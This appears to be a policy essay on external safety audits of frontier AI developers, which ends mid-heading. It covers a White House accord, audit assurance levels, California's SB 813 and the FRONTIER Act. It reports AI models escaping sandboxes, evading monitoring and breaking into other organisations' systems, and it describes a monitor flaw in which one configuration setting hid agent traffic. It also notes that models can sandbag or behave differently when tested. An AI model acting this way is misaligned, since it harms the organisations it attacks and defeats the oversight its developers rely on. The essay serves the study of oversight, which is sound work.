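# Who should choose the safety auditors of frontier AI developers, and whether liability insurance could do the job instead

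## How outside checks on frontier AI developers came about, and what is in dispute

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make claims about safety, for instance that a model will refuse to help build a biological weapon, or that staff would notice if a model began working against its instructions. Much of the evidence for these claims is not public. In an external audit, an outside body is given access to that evidence and checks the claims and the practices behind them. In most current arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

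The largest developers now accept some kind of outside check. People disagree about who should choose the checker, who should pay, and whether to use a hired auditor at all. Some would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake assesses them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later government statements. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

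Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and in use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems they were not meant to access. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls from outside. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

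The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open later laws or regulations, and the signatories read it differently from some of the officials who promoted it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

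The accord had no dates in it. Those came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to:

| What each company promised | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
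| Make public a dated plan for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The last of these is weaker than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. The auditor's deadline is for hiring, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work.

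The accord also has larger gaps. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses technology companies' security and controls. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how anyone should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give its auditor wide access and freedom to investigate, while the other might agree a narrow scope with a friendly firm and let customers take the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors.

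Both firms sell this sort of work and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the gap they point out is real. The terms Mascellino reports include no definition of independence, and the accord had no settled professional standard to borrow. Two weeks before the signing, Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody had yet agreed what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves.

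Two of the six companies have named outside assessors. Anthropic had picked the consultancy Accenture by 19 September, ten days before the accord, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with access like an employee's. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as another evaluator and mentioned early talks with several others. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and presented them as fulfilling the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX appear to have announced no comparable hire by early December, though they could have hired auditors without announcing it.

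It is hard to say whether all of these arrangements count, because the accord gives no test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choices but thinks the Goodfire agreement looks much like contract work. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. That work may well make the models safer, but it is a different service from telling outsiders whether OpenAI's claims are true.

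### From invitation to demand

Outside testing of frontier models began by invitation. In early 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release. The developer decided who tested, for how long and with what access. That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025.

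Government testing continued on a voluntary basis after the order. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials examine new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes this as a shift from the administration's earlier hands-off policy, although the agreements were renegotiated versions of Biden-era ones. A Commerce Department centre, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests the models for cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

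Trump then ordered officials to write a framework by 1 August for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They met the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether the public would ever see it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House briefing that week. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers.

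Over the summer the companies began to ask for more outside checks, partly because of a run of accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify that it was doing what it had promised. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit such evaluators too.

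The proposals made that season all call for outside checks but differ on who should carry them out. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had argued in July for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Musk wanted rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test one another's models before release. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would make outside evaluators compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, cautioned that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change what a company does unless somebody can also require it to fix them.

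Finding checkers whom everyone trusts has proved difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Government testers face the same problem. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report, citing unnamed sources, that staff at the Commerce Department's centre were now reporting informally to a White House office. An auditor hired by a company may be lenient to win the next contract, and a government auditor may be lenient or harsh for political reasons.

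### The terms of the argument

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a hundred practice computer systems and count how often it succeeds. An *audit* is broader. It examines whether the developer's safety claims and practices hold up, and it may include an evaluation. An auditor would want to know whether the company released the same version that was tested, whether anyone acted on the result, and whether the filter that should block hacking requests was running.

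METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to an audit in this sense. METR used non-public information to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and did so.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie, usually financial, that gives an auditor a reason to misreport what it finds. An auditor that earns a fifth of its income from one developer and hopes for another contract next year has a conflict of interest, even if it never softens its findings. Desai gives another example, a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

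*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes others. If a developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers and a court holds the developer responsible, the developer must compensate the hospital for its losses. The prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm. With *liability insurance*, an insurer agrees to pay such damages up to a limit in exchange for a fee, called the *premium*. In *underwriting*, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions.

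Suppose, using invented numbers, that an underwriter thinks a developer has a 1% chance of facing a $100 million claim next year. The expected loss is 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, so the premium has to be higher, say $1.3 million, to cover the insurer's costs and profit. A monitoring system that halved the chance of a claim would cut the expected loss to $500,000. If the underwriter can see the improvement and cuts the premium to match, the developer gets a financial reward for being safer.

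If the underwriter cannot see a developer's safety measures, the premium won't reflect them, and the developer loses the financial incentive to adopt them. An uninsured developer would spend $400,000 on a safety system that saves it $500,000 in expected damages, but a fully insured developer with a fixed premium would save nothing by buying the same system. This tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss is called *moral hazard*.

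A company is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and so has no financial reason to worry about the part it cannot pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $200 million safeguard that removes the risk would cost less than the expected harm but more than the company's expected loss, so its owners would have no financial reason to buy it.

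The leading developers are much richer than that. Basu mentions a reported valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion for OpenAI. A valuation is not cash, however, and it would probably collapse after a disaster. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which Basu also describes, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company could pay for damage on that scale.

### Where the positions part

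The main positions are these, and some of them can be combined:

- Trump and Sacks favour self-policing, with auditors whom the companies hire under a voluntary accord.
- Supporters of licensing want the government to approve private assessors, often under the name of independent verification organisations, from which each developer would choose and which it would pay.
- Desai and others in the audit profession want firm rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and disclosure.
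- Another group would take the choice away from the developer and give it to a government, an industry body or a lottery.
- Advocates of compulsory liability insurance want an insurer's own capital behind the assessment, so that a careless assessor loses money.

A government could also do the assessing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this option in comments on a proposed federal framework that relies on private assessors. A government-run system might be faster to set up and more independent, since it would cover only about five frontier developers. The same comments treat liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give developers a reason to meet their other obligations.

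People disagree partly because they hold different views of how much power governments or companies should have, and evidence will not settle that. Three other disputes are factual. The first is whether auditors report differently when someone other than the audited company selects and pays them. If the difference is small, lotteries and government assignment would gain little, and a licensing system could let developers choose their auditors. The second is whether insurers reduce their customers' risks or only price them. An insurer that only prices risk would be a poor replacement for an auditor. The third is whether anyone can insure frontier AI at all, since underwriters have few past losses to go on and the worst losses might be very large.

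## The case for external audit with access to company secrets

People who want external auditors to see company secrets think a developer can never answer its critics adequately just by publishing more about its models, because some of the evidence should stay secret and the developer benefits when the evidence looks good.

### Why publishing more is not enough

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. They evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face spotted the attack and shut it down, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. Only OpenAI had the records that explained the break-in. In the *Science* article *Who checks what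 AI can do?*, Holz likewise complains that nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could reproduce or verify any of the incidents the companies disclosed that summer.

OpenAI could not safely have published everything it knew. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself help someone build one, and a detailed account of a security system would help a thief. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already withhold some information for this reason. They also think much of what a company could release would need an expert to interpret it.

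Internal reviewers also have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether a model is safe enough to release while working for a company that wants to release it soon. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Even without such pressure, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares safety review with accounting, where a listed company does not decide whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit.

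The software industry group BSA (2024) has defended assessment by a company's own staff. Internal assessment costs less and keeps trade secrets inside the company, away from outside firms with weak security. These are real advantages, but they don't help a customer or regulator who doubts the company's word.

An auditor with inside access reads the secret evidence and publishes a conclusion. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, though he means nothing sinister by it. The public still cannot check the evidence and must trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the audit can be no more reliable than the auditor's competence and independence allow.

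### What the auditor would look at

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of what such an audit would involve. Some of the nearly fifty authors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the paper's proposals. Not every author endorses every claim.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example to attack computer systems or make weapons
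- a model doing harm that nobody intended, including by pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm

For each one, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The scheme does not cover wider effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

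The auditor would examine the whole company, because people may wrongly assume that a sound finding about one product applies to everything else. A developer runs many models at once, and an auditor who tests only a well-guarded public chatbot learns little about an unfiltered research model that can run code on the company's own machines. Settings also change after a test, for instance when someone loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. And a company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) easy to steal, which would give a thief the model without any of its safeguards.

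Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A developer that cannot account for a large share of its computing power, for example, may have trained a model it has not told the auditor about.

There is already some evidence that testers with inside access find flaws that outside testers would miss. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. Changing a single configuration setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors became much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is only one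 case, but no test of the public version of Claude would have found the flaw.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish audits by how much they can establish. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Rough cost | Practicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
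| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through an interface for sending it requests, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; test logs; internal safety arguments; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data, processes and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
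| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can expose glaring failures, but it would miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second model that the company didn't disclose.

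An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns some of the company's tests, checks that customers get the model the company tested, and asks staff how decisions are really made. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. Auditors can look into anything, follow major training runs as they happen, and would probably catch most attempts at concealment. The audit still depends on the monitoring equipment working properly and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At this level, someone other than the developer must also pay for the audit.

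AAL-4 is for readers who think the developer would cheat if it could, and would spend heavily to do it. Several separate teams inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

They recommend AAL-1 now for every frontier developer, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The second group might include, for example, any company that built a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. They want pilots of the two higher levels to start soon.

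The access Anthropic and OpenAI promised this autumn resembles AAL-2 or better, but access is only part of the standard. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

### Three questions an auditor might answer

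In a safety framework, a developer sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. An auditor might ask whether the developer followed its framework, whether the framework is good enough, or whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *compliance review*, which checks whether the company followed its framework, from an *adequacy review*, which checks whether the framework is good enough. For compliance, the paper suggests pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to check procedures, with an evaluation firm that understands frontier models. It rates consulting firms, such as Accenture, low on both frontier AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. Anthropic picked Accenture sixteen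 months after the paper came out, and Accenture's team may have improved since the rating.

A company can easily comply with a framework that commits it to little. If the company writes that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with requirements that the company take a particular step when a test gives a particular result.

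A company can also keep a firm promise and still be unsafe. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test each model's hacking ability before release and, if the score passes a threshold, to release the model only with a filter that blocks hacking requests. The developer tests a new model with the filter off, to see what it can do. The model finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server. Its score passes the threshold, so the developer turns on the filter, checks that it works and releases the model.

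This developer would pass a compliance review, because it ran the test before release and had the filter on when the first customer got access. But the attack happened before release, and the framework has no rule about containing a model during tests, so an adequacy reviewer would fail the developer.

Suppose the developer adds a rule that a monitor must watch its internal agents, and reports that the monitor covers 99% of their activity. The rule is sensible, and the staff believe they are following it. But if a wrong setting hides half of the activity from both the monitor and the count of total activity, the monitor covers 99% of the other half, or about 50% of the total. Only an auditor who tests the evidence will find the error.

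Buck divides this last kind of work into attacking a monitoring system, which produces new facts, and reviewing a developer's safety report, which means judging facts that somebody else produced. He thinks the two jobs need different skills and finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues combine them. Brundage and colleagues do allow for a lead auditor who hires specialists, which partly answers his objection.

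### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), founded by several leading developers, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work, for instance by rerunning a test in which a model fell just short of a dangerous threshold. They can test a safety claim with their own methods. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, which is closer to consultancy than to audit.

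The Forum describes outside assessment as a supplement to internal safety work. Under its approach, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most informative. The report does not cover broader auditing or checks on legal compliance. The Forum's assessor mostly helps the developer decide what to do, whereas Brundage and colleagues want an auditor who helps outsiders decide whether to believe the developer.

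The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these methods have limits. Rerunning a test exactly may require secrets that the developer cannot safely share. A reviewer who only reads documents learns about the system the company meant to build, which may differ from the one it is running. The flaw METR found at Anthropic was probably a mismatch of this kind, and it took an attack on the live system to expose it.

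### Objections

Some of the measurements auditors need are immature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share a single connection with capped use and run out of capacity before finishing a thorough evaluation. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards. It could also hide a dangerous ability by underperforming on purpose, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards.

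Apollo's answer is to give auditors deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. That may help, though nobody has shown that it solves the problem. But much of an audit does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. An auditor can establish whether a monitor was running and whether anyone read its alerts, even if the model can detect that it is being tested. The objection therefore weakens an audit's conclusions about the model more than its conclusions about the company.

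Developers also worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, but it covers third parties in general and does not show how often auditors leak. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because evaluators use the company's devices, the company logs their activity, and nobody has to send credentials over the internet. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that a developer could use to train its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, want arrangements that protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

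An audit can also create legal trouble for the developer. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach, a federal court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. If audits are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one may produce evidence for future lawsuits while a less careful rival produces none. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. That would make developers more willing to take part, but it would also let them keep the worst findings secret.

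Even several million dollars a year in audit fees is trivial for the largest developers, such as OpenAI. Staff time, delay and the shortage of qualified evaluators matter more, and the fixed costs would burden smaller developers most. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that two audits a year are too few when capabilities jump every couple of months, and calls for a law requiring continuous monitoring.

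The hardest objection to answer is the one Desai raised about the accord, that a narrow audit can give false assurance. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* accuses developers of trying to control what outsiders evaluate and how the results are presented.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

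CDT's work suggests that a useful assessment should have a specific goal, cover the harms that matter most, and draw on information about how the developer trained and deployed the model. The goal should be specific because people use words such as "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) documents this and finds that the words risk losing their meaning. In its comments to California's AI working group, CDT (2025) supported the last condition with research.

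Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and would let auditors widen the scope when they find something worrying. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. Assuming the worst can make an auditor less credible. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers. It initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. But if an auditor makes its best guess about what a company hasn't disclosed, a company with something to hide has a reason to stay quiet.

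## Licensed auditors that developers choose and pay

Under a licensing system, each developer would choose and pay a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The government would set the result it wants, let the IVOs compete to check whether developers achieve it, and revoke the licence of any IVO that does the job badly.

The best argument for letting developers choose and pay licensed auditors is that methods for testing frontier models go out of date within months, while a technical rule in a statute can take years to change. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also expects a market for audits to attract people the government would struggle to recruit, such as former engineers from AI companies and staff from the world's AI safety institutes. Auditors could win clients by using better methods and could lose their licences for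 bias or carelessness. The government would need only a licensing office, which is much smaller than an agency that inspects every developer.

Licensing would also settle who counts as an auditor, which the White House accord left open. In *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed two years of failed attempts to require AI audits in the state. It concluded that lawmakers had plenty of interest in audits but no framework for deciding who may conduct them, what standards apply, and how to keep auditors independent and competent.

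### Regulatory markets and private governance

King traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their scheme, the government sets objectives, licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them, and companies have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. A government might, for example, set a maximum rate of injury crashes for driverless cars. Each private regulator could choose its own mix of simulations, road tests and software checks, and would lose its licence if the cars it oversaw crashed too often.

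Licensing auditors works best when the government can count failures. Crashes are common enough to count, but a lax auditor of frontier AI might go years without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge the auditor's methods instead, which takes much more expertise.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version of the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose to be certified by private bodies under government oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A rule that protects a certified company from having to pay for some or all of the harm is called a *liability shield*.

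The nonprofit Fathom has done the most to turn these ideas into legislation. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so lawmakers should create a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no corporate donations, but it had its own interest in its first big bill, California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813* (2025), Fathom sponsored the bill and estimated that only a handful of organisations, itself included, could qualify as certifiers under it.

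### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers. Nobody could have won damages for injury or property damage caused by an AI product that one of them had certified, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. This protection would have covered companies that used the product as well as its developer.

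The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts a certified AI system into its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee thought the liability shield would also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that knew of a danger would be easier to accuse of intentional harm.

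Supporters of the shield argued that developers needed some reason to submit to voluntary certification, and that clear rules about liability might encourage investment. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill as a predictable framework that would not stifle innovation, but called for lawmakers to be careful about who did the certifying. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that no shield was necessary, because a developer that had met good standards could already tell a court so. They added that people harmed by a developer shouldn't lose their right to sue because it had met a certifier's bad standards.

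The legislature moved towards the attorneys' position in two steps:

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do for a developer in court |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Make the court presume that the developer took due care, unless there was evidence to the contrary |
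| Signed in September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, without settling the case |

The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that a Senate committee shelved the bill in May 2025. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, revived it in January 2026, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, also reported in September that the legislature had passed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil had written in July 2026 that the bill had failed, perhaps because the committee had shelved it the year before.

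The liability shield did fail. The presumption of due care is in the bill's 2025 text but not in later versions, according to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives 5 January as the date of the rewritten bill, which replaced the earlier certifiers with IVOs.

The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps only modest provisions. By the start of 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the requirements for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. The law neither requires developers to hire an IVO nor protects them from liability if they do, so they have little reason to take part beyond the trust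 that an approved auditor's report might earn them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that OpenAI backed this summer, would instead make verification compulsory for the largest developers and give them no liability shield. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after critics attacked their earlier draft of nearly 300 pages for overriding too much state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called that draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

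The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
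| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

King supports the bill but finds two faults in these thresholds. First, a company that has spent $10 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would escape the stricter tiers, because they apply only to companies that exceed both the spending and sales thresholds. Second, the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. He would let officials move the computing threshold in either direction and add a test based on what a model can do.

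The annual audit is a compliance review. The auditor needs no licence, but must be competent and have access to people with expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor could not own shares in the developer. The developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

The developer hires a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) of its choice. The IVO decides whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. It considers only catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted weapon or cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

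Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government sets this outcome but leaves much to the verifier's judgment. Suppose everyone expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and the worst accident to cost $2 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of the accident at 2% would calculate an expected loss of $40 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 10% would calculate $200 billion and fail it. Nobody has good data on such probabilities, so two honest verifiers could easily differ by that much, and a developer would have good reason to find out in advance which one would give the lower estimate.

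The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the government at the same time. This stops a developer from withholding a bad report from the government or bargaining over it after delivery, although the bill does not forbid the verifier from showing the developer a draft. If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems. The verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether those plans were good enough. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion and publish a redacted version of the report.

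If a change between reports means that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must tell the developer and the government within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order.

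The bill leaves a large enforcement gap below that level. A developer that withholds records from its verifier faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for declining to follow a recommendation. Commerce might fill some of the gap, because its regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants Congress to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

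### Keeping the verifiers honest

The bill's explicit bans on financial interests and result-dependent fees apply to the annual compliance auditor. For IVOs, whose judgement matters more, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. Those rules could be stricter than those for compliance auditors, but a sympathetic administration could also make them weak. California's law itself bans result-dependent fees for IVOs.

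An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. This requirement will be hard to apply because AI companies would pay for all of an IVO's licensed work. The Under Secretary could ask about an applicant's other income, its investors and where its staff used to work, but every IVO would still need the industry's money.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

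- The plan of work that the verifier submitted to get its licence was materially misleading.
- The verifier departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work.
- A change in its circumstances compromised its independence.
- Its methods became obsolete.
- It failed to meet its other duties under the bill.
- A model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

The last ground does not apply if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record every serious weakness they find. It might also lead them to make long lists of minor recommendations, which would protect them but make the important recommendations harder to spot.

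The threat to revoke a verifier's licence is credible only if developers could hire another verifier. If two verifiers served the whole industry, revoking one licence might leave several developers without a verifier for months, so officials would be reluctant to do it. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, what keeps others out of the market, and what threatens their independence. Congress would at least learn if verifiers had come under developers' influence or the market had become overcrowded, though it would have to pass another law to change much.

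### Why the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits

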